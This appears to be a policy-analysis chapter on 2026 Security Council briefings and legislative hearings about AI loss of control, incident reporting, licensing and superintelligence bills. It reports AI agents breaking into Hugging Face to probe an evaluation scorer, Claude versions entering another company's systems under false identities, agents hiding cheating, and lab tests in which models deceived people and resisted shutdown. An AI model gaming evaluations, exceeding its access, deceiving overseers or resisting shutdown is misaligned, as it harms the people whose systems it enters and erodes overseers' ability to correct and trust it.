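Delegates in Geneva could discuss the preliminary report of the scientific panel that the General Assembly had created the year before. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, presented it on 1 July. They said, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the panel has 40 members from 37 countries, including physicists, doctors, economists and a philosopher. The members took up their posts in February and wrote the report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May.

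Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, said that AI was progressing faster and that power over it was becoming more concentrated. She said that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in sixteen months, and that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. She added that nobody could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions, and that some had already deceived people and resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. Bengio told reporters that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow instructions, norms or laws.

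According to Ressa, the report expressed the panel's minimum level of concern, because forty people who must agree do not settle on the most alarming claim. If she is right, the report is a good guide to what a broad group of experts would accept before the public learned of the summer's incidents. However, her evidence about control came from laboratory tests, which cannot show how often a system would misbehave in ordinary use.

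The panel made no recommendations. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before their release, and noted that the US government had just reinstated two Anthropic models after withdrawing them. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicize the panel and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. Ressa said that governments would decide what to prescribe in Geneva, where they had seats. This overstated the role of the Dialogue, which can convene governments but has no power to bind them.

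Bengio also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but the evidence often arrives after the technology has advanced. The attack on Hugging Face began less than two weeks later.

### How France came to call the meeting

The first AI event of France's September presidency, on 2 September, was an informal dialogue with Latvia about using AI to monitor ceasefires, support peacekeepers and counter disinformation. France had also reserved time for a high-level session during the General Assembly, but would not reveal the subject. ABC Color's *Francia estrena su presidencia de la ONU con debate sobre IA* (2026) reported that Ukrinform, a Ukrainian news agency, expected it to be about Ukraine. The meeting on runaway AI became public on 14 September, when a French diplomatic source said that it would probably take place the following week, according to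 Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). France may have had AI in mind all along. If not, it organised the meeting in about two weeks, while the companies' disclosures were attracting much attention.

Barrot gave his reasons in an article published on 30 October, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and several versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered another company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Both companies had promised to make their models more secure. Barrot concluded that models could act outside the limits their designers had set, and that this was serious enough for the Council. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

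His account simplified what had happened at Hugging Face by saying that the models went in to steal the answers to an exercise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that it seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The difference matters for explaining why the agents broke in, because a lay audience can more easily recognise stealing answers as cheating, but it matters little to the company whose systems they entered.

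Before the meeting, Barrot told reporters that there had been a "loss of control" of certain models that summer, according to ABC Color's Spanish-language report *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). He used the term more loosely than the scientists defined it, which let him treat the incidents as examples of the danger itself, while a scientist might have called them early signs of it.

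France asked members to consider four questions: what risks rapid progress in AI poses to peace, how states and others should respond, which diplomatic and confidence-building measures might contain the threats, and how to evaluate and verify models as fast as companies develop them. Evaluation had come up in the Council before, mostly because a briefer raised it, but this time the president put it on the agenda.

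### Bengio and the argument about a race

Bengio began by telling the ambassadors that AI agents from leading companies had broken their instructions in recent months. He said they had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, and that a person who did the same would have committed crimes. The companies, he said, admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions. He acknowledged that many people took such warnings for a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence and that the dangers were "real and imminent."

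Bengio rejected the claim, often made by leaders of AI companies, that they would like to slow down but cannot because their competitors would overtake them. He said the race was "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices, and he thought they could slow down.

The other briefers partly supported him. Altman disclosed that OpenAI had slowed development on its own in the past because of safety concerns, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each system it released safe, but he also said that managing the risks was too big a task for any one company. A company that stops its own work might lose a great deal of money, and a competitor could still build the same system a few months later. Competitors that agreed to slow down together might also break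 antitrust law, which is presumably why Amodei had asked for antitrust exemptions when he proposed common safety standards earlier that month.

Bengio's solution was to license frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. A licensing scheme requires companies to get a government's permission before they do something, as drug makers must before they sell a new medicine. This would answer part of the companies' objection, because every competitor in the country would face the same rule. It would do less about rivalry between countries, because a government that thinks another country is about to overtake it has reasons to grant licences easily.

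The proposal also put Bengio in an awkward position. In July he had said that the scientific panel must avoid policy advice to protect its credibility, yet in September he called for licensing in a speech that the press attributed to the panel's co-chair. He could do both consistently, since scientists often advise governments in their own names while serving on neutral bodies. But a diplomat could easily have thought that licensing was a finding of the panel, and a government that dislikes licensing now has a reason to distrust the panel's next report.

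### Amodei's proposals

Amodei began with the speed of progress. Four years earlier, he said, AI could barely write a line of code or solve a simple problem from school mathematics, but now it wrote most of Anthropic's code and was solving famous problems that nobody had solved. He thought that another year or two at this rate, perhaps less, would be enough to create what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data centre", meaning AI systems that could do the work of a whole population of top experts.

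He then named the two risks, misuse and loss of control. His example of misuse was a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. He said both risks were serious enough for the Security Council and should not be left to ministries of economics or communications. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* that he called AI the top global security issue.

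Amodei first proposed that states start with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Few governments would publicly oppose such a ban, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop these weapons by any method, and resolution 1540 covers terrorists. The convention's main weakness is that nobody is responsible for checking whether members obey it. A new ban would therefore add most if it included checks on what AI models can do, or duties for the companies that make them, but governments would find those parts hardest to agree on. A more modest defence of the proposal is that rivals need practice at agreeing about AI and could begin with something easy.

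He also wanted evaluation and verification methods that keep up with AI development, and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Jack Clark had asked for something similar on Anthropic's behalf in 2023. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) includes another request, for an international system for reporting serious safety incidents. The events of the summer had made this request more pressing. Such a system would at least address Barrot's worry that governments learn only of the incidents that companies choose to disclose.

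### Altman and Delangue on power

Altman told the Council it had a choice between "a new Renaissance" and an industrial revolution full of upheaval. He saw two main ways AI could go badly: "we could lose control of the future to AI", or a person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its view of the world on everyone else. He wanted standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks, setting safeguards and reporting incidents.

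Altman argued that AI laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He wanted democratic processes and "governments accountable to the people they serve" to shape those decisions. He said that countries that competed and did not much like each other had cooperated on powerful new technologies before, and had to do so again.

Those two ideas are hard to reconcile, because Altman's standard of democratic accountability would exclude some of the governments whose cooperation he was asking for, including China, the most important of them for AI. The standard also leaves open what a company should do if an accountable government decides against strong rules. Altman and Amodei both run American companies, and the American president had told the General Assembly the day before that he would not rein AI in.

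Delangue told the Council what his company had learned from being attacked. He asked for more transparency, including stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He also objected to frightening language about AI. He considered unequal access the biggest risk, because attackers could have stronger AI than defenders, and a handful of companies or governments could have far more of it than anyone else. He recommended open-source models as part of the answer.

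Delangue's best evidence came from the attack on Hugging Face. The company had used a Chinese AI model in its defence because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A defender may need to analyse malicious code or work out how an intruder got in, and a model that refuses anything resembling hacking will not help. But fewer restrictions also help attackers. Delangue's case depends on defenders gaining more than attackers when powerful models spread, and one successful defence does not establish that. Hugging Face also benefits when people use open models, because it hosts them.

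The case for sharing the most capable models is weakest for biological weapons. A company can repair its software within days of an intrusion, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Amodei's worry about terrorists is therefore a reason to restrict these models, while Delangue's worry about concentrated power is a reason to share them. Altman also named concentrated power as a danger, but proposed to deal with it through government standards.

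### What the members replied

Barrot compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the start of the atomic age. He said the international community had to regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that he wanted countries to write the rules together within the UN. He also said AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to understand and control the risks. Taken literally, this would mean slowing AI development whenever safety research falls behind.

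Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, based his main argument on AI companies' warnings. He told the Council that the companies' leaders were saying in stark terms that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He called for companies to be transparent and for governments to prepare better for AI accidents, and said Britain would pursue the subject through the G20.

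Michael Kratsios again spoke for the United States and again opposed global governance. He said that the rapid advance of AI was no reason to pause its development or restrain it with new global structures, and that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices so each country could build its own expertise, and he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits.

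Kratsios had a point about expertise. A government or international body without people who can test a model has to rely on what the company says. But a lack of understanding is a strange reason to let a technology advance without limits, especially when its makers say they do not fully understand it either, and Bengio could have used Kratsios's sentence to argue for licensing.

President Trump had set the American position on 22 September, when he told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Arab News, he said that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not stifle AI, which would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But he promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. He also announced that official American documents would use "superintelligence" instead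 of "artificial intelligence". Kratsios used the new word the next day, when he called the United States the world leader in frontier superintelligence, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

Trump and the executives disagreed less about AI's importance than about what to do about it. Altman had also compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, but as a warning of upheaval. Amodei expected AI to have enormous abilities within two years and took this as a reason for countries to cooperate, while Trump took America's lead as a reason to go faster. Strong claims about what AI can do can therefore support either policy, and a company that makes them to get regulation may help those who want to go faster instead.

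Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said countries should give equal importance to development and security. His position was closer to what the briefers wanted than the American position was, but it was general enough to commit China to very little.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks meant first of all ensuring human control over what AI does. He said each state should decide on those controls for itself, and that any international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. Russia had said in earlier years that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI in general. Its insistence on talks between governments may also have been a comment on the meeting, where company executives spoke before most of the members.

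The session ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24. Puel quotes Barrot as saying at the end of October that the meeting was the first stage of an international effort at regulation, which would take time but was irreversible. The United States can veto any resolution, so a binding one would require Washington to change its policy.

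### The talks between Washington and Beijing

While the Council was meeting, Chinese President Xi Jinping was travelling to Washington for a state visit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said the two countries were discussing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Trump received Xi on 24 September. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and make it serve the public. Altman attended the White House dinner that evening, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

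Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, and that the next exchange was due by November. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement a day later instead called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

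The announcement showed that Trump had objected in New York to rules made by international bodies but was willing to deal directly with the one country he considered a serious competitor. Amodei and Delangue had asked for wider reporting of incidents, and within two days of their briefings the two leading AI powers agreed to a limited version of it outside the UN.

Rivals have made this kind of agreement before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, although each continued to build more of them. Notification is relatively easy to accept because it limits nobody's programme. It is harder to apply to AI because governments controlled nuclear weapons, while private companies run most advanced AI systems and may be the only ones to know that something has gone wrong. A channel between two governments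 is of little use if a company has not told its own government about an incident. Officials would also have to decide when an incident is serious enough to affect national security, and a break-in at a private company might not qualify.

Small states have a further reason to want an arrangement that includes more countries than the United States and China. While the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. RMF24 identified the site as a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. Under an arrangement between Washington and Beijing alone, neither would have to tell Australia about such an intrusion.

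### What was new

Jack Clark, who briefed the Council for Anthropic in 2023, did not mention extinction. In 2026 Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Amodei and Altman had both publicly signed the one-sentence statement about extinction two months before Clark spoke. Their 2026 speeches are therefore better evidence that they had become willing to raise these views at the Council than that they had changed their minds.

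The choice of briefers mattered, as it did when LeCun spoke in 2024. France invited two companies whose models had caused incidents, a company that had been a victim, and the scientist who had warned the Council of catastrophe a year earlier. Shang and Tan noted that all four agreed that AI's rapid development brought risks and regulatory challenges. A president who chooses speakers because of an incident can expect them to describe danger, but Delangue's objections show that they did not all agree on what the danger was.

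Bengio's briefings allow a better comparison because he addressed the Security Council twice in twelve months. In September 2025 he asked governments to plan for loss of control even if the probability was small. A year later he called the dangers imminent and began with what AI agents had already done. The audience is unlikely to explain much of this difference. The incidents are the obvious explanation, but he had also become co-chair of a UN panel, and France had asked a narrower question than Korea had.

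Britain also sounded much less hopeful than in its speeches of 2024 and 2025. Unlike America's shift in 2025, this one did not follow from a change of party in government, since Miliband belongs to the same party as David Lammy, who spoke in 2025. It may reflect the incidents, the presence of the company heads or simply a different minister.

Outside the Council, many leaders still connected AI mainly with war. Guterres warned of "killer robots" the day before the Council met, and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the General Assembly that AI could soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. Barrot had also promised to cover autonomous weapons. The September meeting added loss of control to the Council's older concerns, which remained.

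Incidents replaced forecasts as evidence for only some of the claims. Delangue could describe from experience an AI agent that broke out of a test and attacked a company. Days before the meeting, a UN scientific panel also concluded that the attack offered no guarantee that people could reliably control such systems, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But Amodei's warning about a terrorist with a biological weapon and Altman's about the loss of the future were still forecasts. The incidents make loss of control more plausible because they show that a system can act harmfully without any person asking it to. However, the claim about humanity depends on people being unable to stop a more capable system, which the incidents do not show.

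The briefers also disagreed about what the attack on Hugging Face implied for policy. Bengio saw the summer's incidents as a reason for governments to decide who may build the most powerful systems. Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, thought more people should have those systems.

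## Hearings and debates in legislatures

Legislators can interrupt a witness, repeat a question and point out that the witness has not answered it, whereas members of the Security Council respond to a briefer with speeches of their own. Legislative hearings are therefore better evidence than the Council's records of what AI companies will commit to under pressure. They also show which dangers politicians choose to ask about when each has only a few minutes.

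### The Senate hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, two months before the Council's first meeting on AI, Sam Altman testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee. Its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. The recording presented AI as a tool for deception, as did many of the questions that followed. Senators asked about false information before elections, songs in the style of living musicians and the loss of jobs. Altman shared the panel with Christina Montgomery of IBM, who wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies.

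Blumenthal quoted a 2015 sentence by Altman that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus objected that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told them what it was. When invited to respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that this could happen in many ways.

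Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement about extinction. He plainly had a more specific fear than the one he gave the senators, who heard as much as they did only because another witness intervened. Blumenthal also changed the subject by accident. He had the quotation about human survival in front of him but took it to mean a danger that his voters already understood.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to say in plain English what rules they wanted. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

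The same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, on 25 July 2023. Amodei ordered the dangers by how soon he expected them. Bias and false information were already present. Within two or three years, he said, AI might supply the missing steps that kept most people from making biological weapons, a judgement he based on six months of work with biosecurity experts. Systems that acted on their own and threatened humanity came last. Bengio said human-level AI might be only a few years away and asked governments to prepare. Russell wanted a kill switch whose use would be mandatory if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of event that must have seemed remote at the time of the hearing.

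Jack Clark had spoken to the Security Council for Anthropic a week before Amodei testified, and he too had concentrated on misuse. But Amodei gave senators a date and a method of investigation, while Clark mostly explained to ambassadors why governments needed to be able to test AI at all. The comparison is imperfect because they were different people, though the company and the technology were the same. One plausible reason for the difference is that Congress could pass a law binding Anthropic and the Council could not.

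In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a law that included licensing. Congress did not enact it.

### A closed briefing and two American bills

Senators returned to the larger danger after the incidents of summer 2026. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a private briefing for members of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had an hour, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

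Sanders seems to have wanted senators to hear from a scientist with authority (Hinton), a longtime campaigner for caution (Tegmark), and someone who could describe what the agents had actually done (Cotra). But without a transcript, the public cannot check how many Republicans came or whether anyone challenged Hinton. In September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a closed forum with Altman, Elon Musk and other company heads. He told reporters afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in AI. The question was so general that agreeing committed no one to a particular policy. Closed meetings do, however, let senators admit that they don't understand something.

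Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban the development of superintelligence, halt AI development more generally until the United States had safety regulations, and seek agreement with other countries. The general halt would affect companies soonest, because it covers systems that exist or are nearly ready.

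Anthropic took lawmakers a draft bill that would let the federal government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that companies would also have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The thresholds make the danger concrete enough for a court to consider, which few speeches about AI have done, but an official would still have to predict what an unreleased model might lead to.

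Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. By early December they had not agreed on a plan on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Bills and drafts in circulation, some bipartisan, would set federal safety standards, require continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models, or make companies report incidents. Some lawmakers wanted companies to keep a working kill switch, as Russell had in 2023. Democrats had not settled whether a federal law should override state laws or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee.

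Sanders told the Senate that week that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people say "we cannot control". Russell, still making the same argument, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. The more modest proposals, such as incident reporting, therefore have a better chance than a ban, although they too involve the sort of oversight Trump has dismissed.

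### Westminster before the incidents

British legislators were debating superintelligence well before AI agents attacked computers that summer. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to put "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article in favour of outlawing superintelligence, complained that the government had introduced no such bill.

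MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a room away from the main chamber where they can raise a subject without a binding vote. In a speech republished from the official record by Parallel Parliament (2025), an MP cited new medicines as a benefit of AI and, as a danger, a cyberattack disclosed by Anthropic in November that AI had carried out with very little human help. The attackers were people, so this was an example of misuse.

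The House of Lords soon turned to loss of control. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. According to the House of Lords Library's briefing for peers, his question drew on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about future autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control". In his speech, Fairfax went well beyond MI5. He spoke of risks "including extinction" and feared that there might be only about five years to act (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

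Two ministers replied with uncertainty, without dismissing the danger or offering a new law. Baroness Lloyd told peers later that month that the path and pace of AI development were much debated, although the government's AI Security Institute had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months, according to Parallel Parliament. The institute was tracking abilities that would test the limits of human control. On 3 February, Lord Leong said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, also according to Parallel Parliament.

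A peer spoke of extinction in Parliament, and others debated an international moratorium on superintelligence, half a year before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents made such warnings easier to believe and brought them to many more politicians, but British legislators had not needed the incidents to start discussing the risk. They already had the scientists' warnings and a sentence from MI5, which was perhaps more useful to a politician.

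### Sobel's bill and the government's refusal

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher propose a law in a short speech. The campaign group ControlAI had written the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

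The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, as Mondaq quotes the text. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence, so it would exclude a system that outperformed every living mathematician if officials could easily switch that system off, but it might cover a less intelligent system that could defeat the security services.

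This puts into legal language a point that Critch and Krueger made in 2020, that AI need not reach human level to threaten humanity. It also addresses the complaint that nobody knows what superintelligence means. The drawback is that a company may not know that a model can defeat human authorities until it has trained the model, and by then it has broken the law. The bill therefore also covers "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to a superintelligence, which the government would monitor and restrict. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, ControlAI's published draft, lists this monitoring among the act's purposes, alongside prevention. Much would depend on what ministers list as precursors, since ordinary AI services run on the same kinds of chips.

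Sobel called superintelligence a matter of national security. In an article for PoliticsHome, he described recent events as an early warning shot and wrote that "we may not get many more". He also chairs Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published a much broader and milder proposal within days of the letter. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee asked for a single regulator and for duties that grow with the level of risk, so that low-risk systems would face few requirements. Its members were concerned with privacy, discrimination and people's right to challenge a decision that AI had helped to make. Sobel therefore put forward two quite different accounts of the danger in one month, and the committee's account did not depend on superintelligence.

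The government said Sobel's bill was not the right approach. Bills from backbenchers rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further than its second reading, which the Commons had scheduled for 13 November. Ministers also rejected a legal power to switch off an AI model in an emergency. When an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, a minister answered that several existing rules already applied to AI at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. Those rules apply to a chatbot that misleads a customer, but they are less helpful when a model causes damage while its developer is still testing it.

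Burnham himself faced questions in the Commons that week. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about the Financial Times report at Prime Minister's Questions, where there is little time for follow-up. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it "could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all*.

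### The Business Committee questions the companies

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on 22 September with ten questions. Members asked whether the companies would accept compulsory safety tests before release and compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by AI systems and signs that people had lost control of them, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

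On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee why they had left over safety. Members then put this testimony to representatives of the four companies. Officials from the government and the AI Security Institute appeared last, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Because of this order, each panel had to respond to what the previous one had just told MPs, which a series of prepared statements does not allow.

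The companies disagreed when members asked them whether safety rules should be law. Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, said yes. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some compulsory elements, starting with incident reports. Asked directly about a legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said the company's priority was to work on standards, and Rob Sherman of Meta praised Britain's existing regulators, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Larter's reply would have passed as support for safety in a speech, but the yes-or-no question made it clear that he had not said yes.

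MPs also asked what the companies would do if the intelligence services or the AI Security Institute told them a model was dangerous. Booth-Smith and Duff Gordon both promised to act. But according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, they added that a developer cannot always shut down a model that another firm is running on its own computers. This was one of the most useful answers of the day, because politicians on both sides of the Atlantic were discussing kill switches on the assumption that every model had one.

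Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that it took safety seriously. The model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", he said, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Booth-Smith considered Anthropic's released models safe. He saw cyberattacks as the immediate risk and said that AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons could cause real harm. In a speech on threats the same day, the head of MI5 also singled out biological weapons, but said that AI had not yet been misused in this way.

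The officials' answers did more damage to the government than the companies' answers did to the companies, and they were blunter than a written statement from ministers might have been. Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, conceded that the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model the institute considered dangerous. Cat Little, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, agreed under questioning that the whole system was voluntary for now.

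Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, had wanted such answers. He told Wired that he meant to expose the companies' differences and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. Afterwards he spoke of "disarray among the tech giants", a strong description given that two of the four companies favoured some law and the other two avoided endorsing it. The admissions he sought from de Zoete and Little are still credible, because both were describing their own powers. Members spent less time on how likely a catastrophe is, and a hearing would have been much less able to produce a clear answer to that question.

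The committee later called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or forbid a release. The members listed ten weaknesses in the existing safeguards. Several had come up in the hearings: companies judged their own systems by different thresholds, evaluators had no guaranteed access, and nobody could reliably recall a model once it had been widely copied. The members also said that ministers should decide how much risk society accepts, a limit that Anthropic's American draft would have set at 50 people.

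### Ben Lake's debate and Burnham's four safeguards

Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a debate on 19 November about the risks of advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first debate in the Commons chamber itself on regulating such systems. Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, limits on what he called runaway machine intelligence, and British leadership through the G20. The word "runaway" needs no definition for constituents and describes what people fear a system will do, unlike "superintelligence", which describes how clever it is.

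He also praised AI for driving growth and scientific discovery, then pointed to reports that AI had hacked companies and breached government systems. Backbench debates like this one let MPs put a case on the record and require a minister to reply. They are less useful for establishing facts, because no witnesses are present and members who cite an incident do not have to explain how it happened.

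On 30 November Burnham first appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other select committees and questions the prime minister at length. He said that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to do significant harm, and that the prospect of AI building better AI without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press (2026). He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he included the institute's statement that it was highly uncertain.

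He proposed an international agreement on four safeguards, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
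- The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" at its Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The AI Security Institute is to publish technical standards for discussion before then. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The first safeguard concerns alignment, although Burnham did not use the word there. It differs from the others because a government can order a company to report incidents or admit inspectors, but not to know how to make AI do what people want. Bengio told reporters in July that nobody could yet guarantee this. The first safeguard would bind companies only if the compact also required them to stop when they could not meet it, which Burnham did not propose. In the meantime he asked companies to be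 transparent and offered them the institute's help, so the voluntary system that Little had described to MPs in October remained in place.

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had forced the government to take services offline the week before. Burnham told MPs that the speed of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though reports may have risen partly because victims had learned to look for AI. Both are evidence of suspected misuse, since investigators had not yet established who was responsible. They provide little evidence about whether AI will escape human control, which was the concern of the principle Burnham drew from the day.

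Under questioning, Burnham admitted that others had had to persuade him to give the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. He was now "extremely relieved" that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* had also noticed the change, and one thought it had taken the attack and the institute's letter to persuade him. Burnham had resisted a ban in September, when Hubinger and others were already warning of extinction. By November his officials had warned of the risk in writing and his government had been a victim of the attack. This fits the commentator's view, though Burnham had also just spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

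### New York, and what pressure produces

Incidents and resignations led to inquiries elsewhere, including a parliamentary hearing in Australia, whose government had suffered an intrusion by an OpenAI agent. A resignation did more to prompt the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and he repeated the warning to the council. Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reported that he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, possibly to the point of extinction. According to the council's speaker, Julie Menin, quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify only after the council threatened to subpoena them.

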